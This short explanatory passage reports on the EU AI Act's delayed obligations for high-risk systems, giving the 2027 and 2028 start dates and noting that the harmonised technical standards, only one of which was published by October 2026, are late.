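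The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
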